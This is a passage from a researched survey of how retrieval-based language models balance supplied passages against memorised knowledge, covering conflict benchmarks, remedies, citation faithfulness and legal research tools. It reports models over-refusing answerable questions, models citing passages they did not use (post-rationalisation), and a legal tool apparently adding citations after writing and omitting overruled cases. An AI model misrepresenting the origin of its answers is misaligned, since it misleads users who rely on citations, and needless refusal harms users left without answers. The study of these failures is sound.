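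The measure is also uninformative when a model never learned the original fact, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out. Such a model can't revert to that fact, so its ratio will be low whether or not it normally keeps to its passages.

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Google's T5 model, with between 60 million and 11 billion weights, to answer questions from passages. The ratio rose with model size from under 15% to at least 50%, both on questions from the fine-tuning set and on new questions with answers that also occurred in that set. In one comparison, the ratio was 29.5% for questions from the fine-tuning set but only 1.5% for new questions whose answers did not occur there. Much of what these models had "memorised" therefore seems to have come from fine-tuning rather than the pretraining corpus. The ratio shows that an answer came from the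 weights, but it does not show which stage of training put it there.

The models also reverted to memorised answers more often when the passages used to fine-tune them matched the questions poorly. In a later study, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), the problem nearly disappeared with good retrieval. The models in that study learned from several passages per question, and their memorisation ratios stayed below 3.6% on one set of questions and below 8.5% on another.

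### What ClashEval found

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested whether models could tell when to trust a passage. They put 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, news and Olympic records to six models, first without a passage and then with one. Some passages were correct, and the team had altered others by amounts that ranged from slight to absurd. The results depend heavily on whether the passage or the model's own closed-book answer was right:

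| Model | Own answer right, passage wrong: followed passage | Own answer right, passage wrong: kept own answer | Own answer wrong, passage right: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 4.2% |

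ClashEval mainly found that models too readily adopt wrong passages. Its abstract says that language models do so over 60% of the time, although only the two OpenAI models reached that figure. Later papers also cite ClashEval for the opposite failing. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) cites it as showing that even the best models "frequently ignore the retrieved content" when it conflicts with what they learned. This is true when the passage was wrong and the model's own answer was right. When the passage was right and the model was wrong, the models kept their own answer only 4% to 7% of the time.

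Wu and colleagues counted it as a success when Claude Opus kept its own correct answer. In a narrow-source product, the same behaviour would be a failure, because the product is supposed to report what the source says. By that standard, Claude Opus was the least faithful of the six models in these cases, and even GPT-4o answered from its weights about a third of the time.

A model was less likely to follow the passage when it was more confident in its closed-book answer, the one it gave without the passage, or when the passage was implausible. When the probability of the closed-book answer was 10 percentage points higher, the model followed the passage between 1 and 4.5 percentage points less often. GPT-4o accepted a passage that moved a man's birthplace from Simferopol to Sevastopol, but not one that moved it to "Simpsonsopolis".

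Wu and colleagues deliberately used far more wrong passages than a real search would return, so these are not error rates for products in use. The models also date from 2024.

### Newer commercial models

Some commercial models of 2026 almost always follow a single passage that contradicts what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this with 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film, each preceded by a sentence that gave a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

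The models followed the source less often when they had already given an answer. In this version, the context contained the question, the model's own closed-book answer, and then a message that a new source contradicted that answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the new source 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. The same situation could arise in ordinary use if a chatbot answered one question from its weights and then retrieved a passage for the follow-up.

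Models followed a contradicting source less often when the subject was well known. After committing to an answer, Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, followed the source in 84.6% of cases for the most obscure third of the subjects but only 53.8% for the best known. All five models in the study showed this trend. It could matter for scripture chatbots, because the training data probably contains famous verses many times. A model that has memorized one translation of a verse might reproduce that wording even when the named source is a different translation.

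The high rates don't prove that models have become more likely to follow supplied text since ClashEval, because the questions and passages were different. A bare sentence contains no sign that it is false except the claim itself, but Longpre and colleagues' altered passages often contained other clues. In one, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. Jeripity Venkata thinks this difference explains much of the disagreement between early studies, some of which found that models kept to what they had learned in training and others that they followed the passage.

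### When the passages don't hold the answer

A faithful product should abstain if its named source doesn't settle a question. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on this. It started with questions that the leading models could answer from the supplied passages, then damaged the question or the passages in one of 176 ways. For example, a passage might no longer name the chief executive the user asks about, or give two different figures for a company's revenue. Some of the damage was slight enough that a careful reader could still answer.

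The models had to answer or refuse, and a refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason. Claude 4 Sonnet did best with one document, at 73.0%. With several documents, DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 47.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet fell to 36.1%. Larger models did no better at this than smaller ones, and more time to reason didn't help either.

A model can also refuse too often. In the single-document test, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. A product that refused this often would seldom go beyond its source, but many users would give up on it.

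RefusalBench doesn't show how many of the improper answers came from outside knowledge. The single-document questions came from a well-known public collection, so a model may have recalled the missing fact, but it may also have guessed or misread the passage.

Irrelevant passages cause a related problem. A search that always returns the five closest passages will return five even when none is useful. Jeripity Venkata's *Three Regimes* describes an earlier study of six models in which putting a passage before a question kept them from using an answer learned in training in over 60% of cases, even if the passage was irrelevant. This suggests that irrelevant text can suppress outside knowledge without supplying anything to replace it.

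Some irrelevant text seems to lead a model to use outside knowledge. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), by Alibaba and university researchers, tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by adding passages that resembled the question but were off the topic. Accuracy fell from 71% to 59%, or to 56% when the added passages were contradictory instead. The paper concluded from examples of the errors that the off-topic text had prompted the model to recall unrelated facts.

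### When a passage needs interpreting

Most of these tests use questions that can be answered in a word or two. Chatbots usually write paragraphs, in which one sentence may come from the passage and the next from the model's weights. Oestreich and colleagues developed a method for these longer answers. Their system takes an engineer's short request for an electronic device, retrieves passages about similar designs and writes a full project description.

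A language model breaks the description into claims of the form subject, relation, object, such as "regulator, maximum current, 5 A". It does the same for the request, the passages and a reference description that serves as the model answer. Another language model then decides which of these texts, if any, support each claim. The share of outside knowledge is

(claims found in neither the request nor the passages) / (all claims in the answer)

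Even with relevant passages, this share was 42.7% for a model with 7 billion weights and 49.9% for one with 72 billion. The reference description supported only about half of these outside claims. Without passages, the shares were 60.8% and 65.2%, so retrieval lowered them by only 15 to 18 percentage points.

The system has to turn a request of about 170 tokens and passages of about 230 tokens into a description several times as long, which encourages it to use outside knowledge. Some claims may also be in the wrong group, since the automatic sorting agreed with human judges only 80% of the time. The figures can't be applied directly to a chatbot that gives a two-line answer from a long document. They are more relevant to a devotional app that expands one verse into a page of advice, since the verse can't supply most of that page either.

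Retrieval alone can't remove this kind of outside knowledge, because applying a verse to modern life requires some knowledge of modern life.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to use only the passages, and it is often the only one available to a product maker who rents a model. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed passages more often under a strict instruction than under a loose one that allowed it to use its judgement. In Jeripity Venkata's study, models followed a contradicting sentence almost 100% of the time when told to answer only from the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

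Small models respond less well. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, compared several remedies on Llama 3 8B. One of their tests used altered passages. Another used correct passages and questions to which the model, without a passage, consistently gave an answer that the passage contradicted. The table shows the memorisation ratio for both tests, and for the second also how often the model gave the passage's answer:

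| Remedy | Ratio, altered passages | Ratio, correct passages | Gave the correct passage's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Instructions | 17.1% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% |
| Fine-tuning that includes altered passages | 6.4% | 9.0% | 69.5% |
| ParamMute | 4.4% | 8.0% | 71.1% |

The instructions worked well on the altered passages. On the correct passages, they reduced memorised answers by about 3 percentage points, but they also reduced correct answers by more than 12 points. The ratio hardly changed because both kinds of answer became rarer. A maker who tested an instruction only on altered passages would miss the drop in correct answers.

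Training a model on altered passages makes it more likely to follow a passage that contradicts what it memorised. When Longpre and colleagues added such passages to the fine-tuning data, the memorisation ratio on questions from that data fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on the original versions of those questions fell from 70.9% to 64.9%, but it rose on new questions and on news articles, where memorised answers had been less useful.

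Ju and colleagues have published 99,094 training examples of this kind, which their software made by swapping names, dates and numbers in existing question sets. In one, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes to Kiyomori instead of Bernadette Soubirous. The software makes these swaps without regard to meaning, so another passage places a man's birth in "Amritsar, Illinois". In a third printed example, the passage still names the Maldives but the training answer is Sri Lanka, which would teach a model not to follow the passage.

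The software also discarded 43% of the original questions, most often because the answer was not a name, date or number that it could recognise. Copying a changed name is a narrower skill than keeping to a source's account of forgiveness, which can't be changed by swapping a single word.

### Turning down the layers that recall facts

A language model consists of two alternating kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one part of the text to another, which allows a model to copy from a passage. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, and earlier research suggests that they store much of what a model has memorised. In Llama 3 8B, Huang and colleagues found that some of the later feed-forward layers were more active when the answer contradicted the passage. They multiplied the output of the eight layers with the largest difference by a factor λ:

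damped output = λ · (normal output)

With λ = 1, the model is unchanged. The researchers used λ = 0, which removes these layers' contribution, and then fine-tuned the damped model to prefer answers that depend on the passages.

As the table shows, this combination did only slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning. Across six sets of questions with correct passages, the average memorisation ratio was 14.9% for the original model and 8.3% for ParamMute. The ratio was 9.3% without the damping and 8.6% without the final fine-tuning, so the effects of the two parts largely overlap.

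Damping leaves the finished model very poor at producing correct answers without passages. That may be welcome in a narrow-source product, provided the model abstains instead of inventing an answer. Damping also requires access to the model's internals, which makers who rent a model don't have.

The right parts to damp may also be hard to find. Other researchers have tried to steer models through attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, some of which appeared to rely mainly on the passage and others on memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports later findings that heads can switch between these roles when the degree of conflict between the passage and memory changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not steer a model reliably.

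*SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small control on every feed-forward layer, so no layers have to be chosen in advance. Each control multiplies its layer's output by a number between 0 and 2, which can change with each token. On six sets of questions, the average score of a model with 1.7 billion weights rose from 56.0 to 67.0, compared with 65.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. The score of a model with 8 billion weights rose only from 75.1 to 75.9.

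SPARK's main advantage is that it damages a model's other abilities less than full fine-tuning does. On a broad test of general knowledge, the smaller model lost 1.2 points with SPARK and 5.1 with full fine-tuning. But a multiplier above 1 strengthens the layers that recall facts, and the training rewards answers that match a reference. The model can therefore learn to use more outside knowledge when the passages are poor, which suits a general assistant better than a product sold as using only one book.

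A third approach looks for conflicts before the model answers. The system in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* splits the passages into single statements, drops the irrelevant ones and feeds the rest to the model one at a time. A probe, a small separate program trained on the model's activations, then predicts whether each statement contradicts what the model has learned. The system marks the conflicting statements, and fine-tuning teaches the model to give them more attention. On one test with altered passages, Llama 3.1 8B gave the passage's answer 91.7% of the time with this system and 49.0% without it. On a more ordinary reading test, the gain was smaller, from 46.0% to 53.3%.

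None of these methods is designed to make a model abstain. Muhamed and colleagues found that abstention depended on a model's post-training and not on its size, and they conclude that training can improve it. A simpler option is to refuse whenever the model's confidence is low. Longpre and colleagues found that confidence fell in about 74% of cases when they altered a passage from familiar material, so a confidence threshold would catch many conflicts. As they point out, refusing only replaces wrong answers with no answers, and the model still doesn't use the passage.

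### The risk of obeying a wrong passage

A model that always follows its passages will repeat their errors, as GPT-4o often did in ClashEval. Training can make this worse. Oestreich and colleagues fine-tuned one version of their small model only on relevant passages. When given irrelevant passages, it took 38.8% of its claims from them, compared with 9.5% before fine-tuning. It included 31.9% of the facts in the reference description, down from 71.1%. Versions that had also seen irrelevant passages in training did not deteriorate in this way.

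*Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a training method designed to make models more selective. The model being trained answers a question with a passage in its context, a stronger model criticises the answer, and a third model decides when to stop the debate. The researchers compare the answers from each round with the known correct one and label whether the weights, the passage or both support it. After fine-tuning makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, the finished product does not need the debate.

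On three sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary retrieval answered 8–13% correctly when given wrong passages, compared with 26–32% when given none. After TRACE training, it answered 37–48% correctly with wrong passages, and its score with correct passages rose from 66–74% to 87–91%.

The trained model did better than it had when answering without passages before training, so better judgement about when to ignore a passage probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. It may also have learned facts during fine-tuning or used the parts of the passages that were still correct. TRACE was less successful when useful and useless passages appeared together, which is common in real searches. On one such set, for instance, Qwen2.5-7B with TRACE scored 29.3%, while a rival method scored 31.5%. The training data also excluded questions that neither the passage nor the weights could answer, so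 TRACE doesn't teach the model when to decline to answer.

A more basic problem for a narrow-source product is that whenever a TRACE-trained model contradicts its passage, the answer comes from outside knowledge, even if it is true. Someone who asks a medical product about a dose would probably want a misprint corrected. But someone who asks a Lutheran catechism chatbot for the number of the commandment against killing wants "fifth", even if most web pages say "sixth". Training that rewards the generally accepted answer could push the model towards the wrong one for that user.

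When a retrieved passage conflicts with what the model learned in training, the right response depends on where the error arose. If the named source itself is mistaken, a faithful product should still report its content. If the search returned an outdated edition or a passage about something else, the product shouldn't rely on it. With only the conflict to go on, the model can't reliably distinguish these cases.

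Supplying more passages doesn't ensure that a model relies on them. GPT-4o made fewer errors when Wu and colleagues gave it five documents instead of one, but it did so by relying more on its weights. It adopted the wrong answer in 38% of cases, down from 58%, and kept its own answer in 54%, up from 36%.

A product could instead report what the passage says and add a separate note that the general model has learned something different. The probe in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* might be used to trigger this note, since it detects a conflict without identifying which side is right. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, the probe misclassified 12% to 18% of statements in question sets it had not been trained on.

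## What citations prove in legal and document tools

Many narrow-source products attach a citation to each claim in an answer, usually a link to a passage in the named source. A citation can have three properties, and each needs a different check:

- Existence: the cited text is real.
- Support: the cited text backs up the sentence.
- Origin: the model used the cited text to write the sentence.

A user can open a citation's link to check that the source exists, and read the cited passage to check that it supports the answer. Neither check shows whether the answer came from that source, because a model can answer from what it learned in training and then attach a passage that fits.

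Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the search returns one passage saying that Berlin is the capital and another saying that Berlin has the best nightlife. A general model can write "Berlin" without using either passage. If it then cites the passage about the capital because the word "Berlin" appears there, the user sees the same answer and link as if the model had relied on that passage. If it cites the nightlife passage instead, a careful user will notice that the passage doesn't support the answer.

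Wallat and colleagues call this habit post-rationalisation. They call a citation faithful only if it has both support and origin, whereas a faithful answer, as defined earlier, needs only support.

For a fact like the capital of Germany, it hardly matters whether a product's answer comes from its source or from the model's training data. It matters more when a user takes a series of good citations as evidence that the product will rely on its source for the next question. A model that has been answering from its training data may look reliable until a question depends on an unusual or newly revised part of the source.

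### Testing for origin

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model first answered questions from Wikipedia passages and cited them. The researchers then copied a short cited phrase from each answer, added it to a different passage and asked again. The phrases were mostly two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", so a passage with one added was poor evidence for the answer.

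Among the new answers that repeated the phrase, Command R+ cited the doctored passage 12% of the time when the passage came from a random document, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with a stricter count. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the Wikipedia article on Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article on Ledger was still in its context. The share of claims that switched to the doctored passage was 9% to 15% on three question sets based on Wikipedia and 2.9% on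 a set based on web pages.

Khan and Bhuyan also showed that counting a citation anywhere in an answer can mislead. When they doctored a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence, 79% to 90% of the new answers cited it somewhere. These citations could be repeats, since all of the original answers had cited the passage too. Some of the 55% that Wallat and colleagues reported may also be repeats, depending on how strictly they matched citations to phrases.

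A citation that moves so easily is weak evidence of where the answer came from, but the move doesn't prove that the answer came from the model's weights. The model may have taken the actor's name from the article on Ledger and then cited the wrong passage.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested where the answer itself came from, using altered passages like those in the conflict studies above. They changed a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the passages and the model's answer. If the model still gave the original number, they counted the claim as coming from its weights. This happened for 1.2% of claims with the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion weights), 13.3% with the largest they tested (14 billion) and 15.7% with Llama 3.1 8B.

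Most of these claims still had citations. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from the weights had one, about the same share as for claims from the passages. For instance, after the researchers changed the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952 in every passage, Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages.

The rates depend on details of the test. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a model could still read the right year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. Older studies that left titles unchanged may have overestimated how much models rely on their weights for the same reason. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B also rose with the size of the change, from 4.6% when the false year was two to five years off to 16.3% when it was 120 to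 200 years off. The test therefore partly measures how often models reasonably reject an absurd date.

In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model's answer included the altered number, the number it had learned and an objection to the source, much like the separate note suggested at the end of the last section. One answer gave 2029 as the year the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, and added that this could be an error in the information provided. Abbas and colleagues found this in only a handful of answers from the other models.

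### Why checking support doesn't settle origin

Developers often check citations automatically with a small model that judges whether a passage supports a sentence. Abbas and colleagues tested whether low support ratings from four such checkers could identify claims that came from the weights. They scored each checker by how often it rated a random claim from the weights as less supported than a random claim from the passages. Guessing would score 0.5, and the checkers averaged 0.53.

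Abbas and colleagues say this happens because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. That explains ordinary use, where the passage usually matches what the model learned in training, so even a perfect check that the passage supports the claim wouldn't show where the claim came from. But it doesn't explain this result, which mainly shows that these checkers are bad at spotting a wrong date. The researchers had removed the original number from every passage, so the cited text contradicted the claim and a competent checker should have noticed.

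Comparing the probability that the model gave to the number with and without the passages was a better signal. It scored 0.79 on average, but it mostly detected whether the model had already learned the fact. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the numbers without any passages, but when it was given an altered passage, it followed the passage for 191 of them. If a product used this signal to warn its users, then for every model tested, more than half of the warnings would be wrong. The method also needs token probabilities that the leading commercial models don't provide.

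Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the same question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which changed the decision to cite. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?" and a document about Kampala, the decision depended heavily on whether "Uganda" appeared in both. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among those that affected the decision most.

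This suggests that whether the model cites depends partly on a name-matching process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. The detailed analysis covers one small model and short questions built on a single template, so it might explain the moving citations in other models but is not yet a general explanation.

### The Stanford study of legal research tools

The legal research company LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Taken literally, the claim means only that the cited cases exist, since a link can lead to a real case that has nothing to do with the sentence citing it.

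*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested such products on 202 legal questions. The researchers, from Stanford and Yale, wrote or collected the questions and registered them publicly before the tests, so that nobody could suspect them of picking ones the products had failed. Some questions came from bar exam practice or concerned law that differs between courts. Others had a false premise, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian was guilty of stealing sunlight from solar panels.

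Between March and May 2024, the researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and to two products from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They also tested GPT-4 without giving it any documents. Lawyers on the team graded the answers by hand, and a second grader agreed with the first on 85% of a sample.

Magesh and colleagues grade whether citations exist and whether they support the answer. A correct answer is grounded if it cites applicable law that supports its main claims, and misgrounded if the cited law doesn't support them or doesn't apply. In their example, an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites Obergefell v. Hodges, but misgrounded if it cites Miranda v. Arizona, a case about police questioning. They count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded.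 Refusals and correct answers without citations count as incomplete.

By these definitions, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, answered 65% accurately and gave incomplete answers to 18%. Westlaw hallucinated on 33%, with 42% accurate and 25% incomplete. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one question in six but gave incomplete answers to 62%, largely because it searched only a library of practice guides. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*.

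The comparison between Westlaw and GPT-4 is the most useful for judging retrieval, because the Westlaw tool appeared to run on GPT-4. The gain of ten percentage points is modest, and part of it came from Westlaw answering less often. Excluding incomplete answers raises Westlaw's rate to 33 / (33 + 42), or 44%, and Magesh and colleagues found no significant difference from GPT-4 on this measure. The same calculation for Lexis+ AI gives 21%. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to contain an error.

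The questions were deliberately hard, and the percentages don't estimate how often a lawyer would get a bad answer in daily work. Both companies disputed the results. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had shown a lower rate, but it did not publish them, according to LLRX.

### Search, reasoning and outside knowledge

Magesh and colleagues compared the bad answers with the documents each product had retrieved and assigned likely causes. An answer could have more than one:

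| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Cited law did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreed with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The first row is a search problem. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI retrieved a definition of "moral turpitude", a different concept with a similar name. The second row covers law from the wrong court, statute or period. The cause may be the search or the model's use of what it found.

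Reasoning errors occur after a successful search. Westlaw found the right passage in a case about the online game Second Life, but it attributed an announcement by the game's maker to the court. In other answers, it reported the opposite of what a court had decided.

The table doesn't show how much the products relied on outside knowledge. The researchers could see which documents a product had retrieved but not which parts reached the model, so they couldn't separate the effect of the weights. Their hallucination rate therefore doesn't measure how often a product used outside knowledge. By their definition, an answer that accurately reports an overruled case from the search results is a hallucination, even though everything in it came from the named source. An answer that the model wrote from its weights and then supported with a suitable case counts as accurate.

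Two answers about abortion law show how hard it is to find the cause of an error. In 2022 the Supreme Court overturned Planned Parenthood v. Casey, which had allowed states to restrict abortion as long as they did not impose an "undue burden". Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both still presented this test as current law. The pretraining corpus might be the cause, since it presumably contains decades of writing that treats Casey as binding.

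The Lexis+ AI answer, however, has a simpler explanation. It relied on the cited document, a real case that described the old test. Ask Practical Law AI cited three articles that all discussed the reversal, one of them with "Overturning of Roe" in its title. Outside knowledge is a more plausible source there, but the model could also have taken a sentence of legal history from one of the articles without the sentence that followed.

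Westlaw cited a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that supposedly made certain deadlines "jurisdictional", meaning that a court has no power to extend them. No such paragraph exists, and Westlaw apparently invented the rule. Magesh and colleagues traced the idea to a 1996 bankruptcy case in the search results, so even a fabricated rule can originate in the named source.

The researchers also noticed that Westlaw's product sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that it wrote its answer first and then added citations, leaving out any case that Westlaw's own database marked as bad law. If so, readers could not see the source of the statements that most needed checking, and the remaining citations were not evidence of where the answer came from.

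### Later versions of the legal tools

The products from the Stanford study have changed since 2024. LexisNexis renamed Lexis+ AI to *Lexis+ with Protégé* in February 2026, and Thomson Reuters now promotes CoCounsel Legal as AI "grounded in Westlaw and Practical Law content". The 2024 percentages shouldn't be applied to either product.

In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a comparison based on 200 questions about US law. Three specialised legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%, according to LLRX. A group of human lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT could search the web, so the comparison doesn't show how much retrieval itself improves accuracy. It suggests that a restricted legal database brought little or no gain in accuracy over the open web, though lawyers may still prefer it for its more authoritative citations.

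The market leaders were missing from Vals AI's legal research benchmark, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted on the day of publication. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis chose not to take part, and vLex withdrew its product, Vincent AI, before the results came out, as LawNext (2025) reported. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. When vendors can withdraw after a test, the published scores may look better than those of the whole market.

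In a separate trial in late 2024, which LLRX also describes, 127 law students worked on legal tasks. Those who used Vincent AI, which retrieves legal documents, made about as many false statements as those who used no AI. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval produced better analysis but included more made-up material. The trial measured students and software together, so some students may have caught the software's errors.

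Court cases provide examples of failures but no error rates, since nobody counts the briefs without mistakes. Many involve citations to sources that don't exist. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer in November 2026, in part for dishonesty about four cases that AI had invented. LLRX reports close to 1,000 documented filings containing material invented by AI.

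The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) is more relevant to narrow-source products because the cited authorities were real. A court-appointed lawyer had told a staff member to upload court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel and have it draft the appeal briefs. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief* (2026) reported that the judges first grew suspicious when they saw the main brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". According to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*, that brief contained inaccurate quotations and misrepresented what courts had decided.

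The judges held that citing real authorities did not excuse the lawyer, who had failed to check the output. A product tied to a database of real cases is likely to fail this way, by citing real cases that don't support its claims. It is unclear from the case whether the false quotations came from the model's weights or from a garbled reading of the documents. But the case shows that the problem Magesh and colleagues described still existed when the lawyer used CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025.

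### A newsroom test with 300 documents

Journalists and other professionals also use tools that answer from documents the user uploads. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested three of these tools on the US legal fight over banning TikTok. They collected 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers, and wrote five queries that ranged from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases. They ran each query with 10, 100 and 300 documents.

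NotebookLM, a Google product that retrieves passages and cites them, produced at least one hallucination in 2 of 15 outputs, or 13%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the documents in its context at once, did so in 6 of 15, and ChatGPT in 4 of 10, or 40% each. ChatGPT has fewer outputs because it accepted no more than 100 documents. (The paper's results section swaps the counts for Gemini and ChatGPT, but the percentages are the same either way.)

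These rates are rough because the test had 40 outputs and one grader. Two more bad outputs would have doubled NotebookLM's rate. The tools also used different models and handled documents differently, so the test can't show whether NotebookLM did better because of its citations.

Most of the tools' errors were overconfident interpretations that went beyond what the document supported. For example, one tool described an article as "written for a general audience", although nothing in the text indicated this. In other cases, a tool presented a senator's opinion about the dangers of TikTok as fact. The tools rarely invented names or numbers.

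Only some of these errors involve outside knowledge. A remark about the intended audience adds content that the document lacks. The model presumably based it on the article's style and on what it had learned about similar articles, so the claim came at least partly from training. The same may be true of ChatGPT's statement that US lawmakers saw a ban as a response in kind to Chinese policy. This idea was not in the cited document, but it is a common argument in public debate and was probably in the model's training data.

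Restating a senator's opinion as fact is different, because the content does come from the source. The model has only left out who said it, which makes the answer unfaithful without adding any outside knowledge.

A product can reduce added content by deleting any sentence without a supporting passage, but that filter would probably keep the senator's claim, since a passage contains the same words. To catch this error, someone has to check who is speaking in the source as well as what they say. In a religious product, the same error could present one commentator's view as the teaching of a whole church.

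### Does NotebookLM have general knowledge?

NotebookLM has a reputation for using only what its users upload. When it launched in 2023, Pierce wrote in The Verge that it offered a model "trained only on the documents you care about" (*Google's AI-powered notes app is now called NotebookLM, and it's launching today*). In 2026, The Next Web wrote that it grounds answers "exclusively in user-provided sources rather than the open web" (*Google renames NotebookLM to Gemini Notebook*).

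The first description uses "trained" loosely, since uploading a document doesn't train a model. Many accounts of scripture chatbots use the word the same way. NotebookLM runs on Google's general Gemini models and moved to Gemini 3.5 in June 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Gemini 3.5 and Antigravity come to Google NotebookLM* (2026). The second description covers what the model reads but omits what Gemini learned in pretraining.

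Google's description of NotebookLM is looser than either. In *Do better research with NotebookLM*, a post on Google's blog, Wuellner and Bin Shafqat (2026) write that people use it as a "collaborative knowledge and research partner" that helps them organise their thinking and find deeper connections. Finding such connections takes general knowledge, as does applying a verse to modern life.

The product's scope has also widened. The June 2026 update made it easier to add web pages as sources. In July 2026, Google's *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (2026) announced the new name and said that the product would do more across Google's other services while remaining a separate tool. Hagar and colleagues ran their test in July 2025, before these changes and on an earlier model, so their 13% describes an older version of the product.

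### What citations do to users' trust

Citations could make users more careful, by giving them something to check, or less careful, by making an answer look already checked. Van Dort and Heuss point to earlier research in which explanations, even misleading ones, increased people's trust in AI. Citations differ somewhat from explanations, because a reader can follow a link and find that it is wrong. Wallat and colleagues say that citations increase trust, but they measured only the model's behaviour, and they call for more research on how people respond.

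A direct experiment would show people the same answers with no citations, with supporting citations and with irrelevant ones, and record how much they trusted each answer and how many links they opened. If irrelevant citations raised trust as much as supporting ones, people would be trusting answers for having citations, whether or not the citations supported them.

The effort of checking probably matters too. A lawyer testing one sentence from a legal tool has to open the case, find the passage, work out whether the court or a party is speaking, and make sure no later decision has overruled it. Magesh and colleagues think a misleading citation to a real case may be more dangerous than an invented case, because a quick search exposes the invented one.

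## Products whose sources are chosen for their outlook

Some makers choose a product's sources for their political or religious outlook, but rent the general model from a developer with no such aim. An answer can then reflect the chosen sources, the maker's instructions or the model's weights.

### Truth Search AI

Trump Media & Technology Group, which owns Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, opened a public test of a search tool called Truth Search AI in August 2025. The tool runs on technology from Perplexity, whose main product searches the web and writes an answer with links. In its launch announcement, Trump Media (2025) quoted a Perplexity executive promising "direct, reliable answers with transparent citations".

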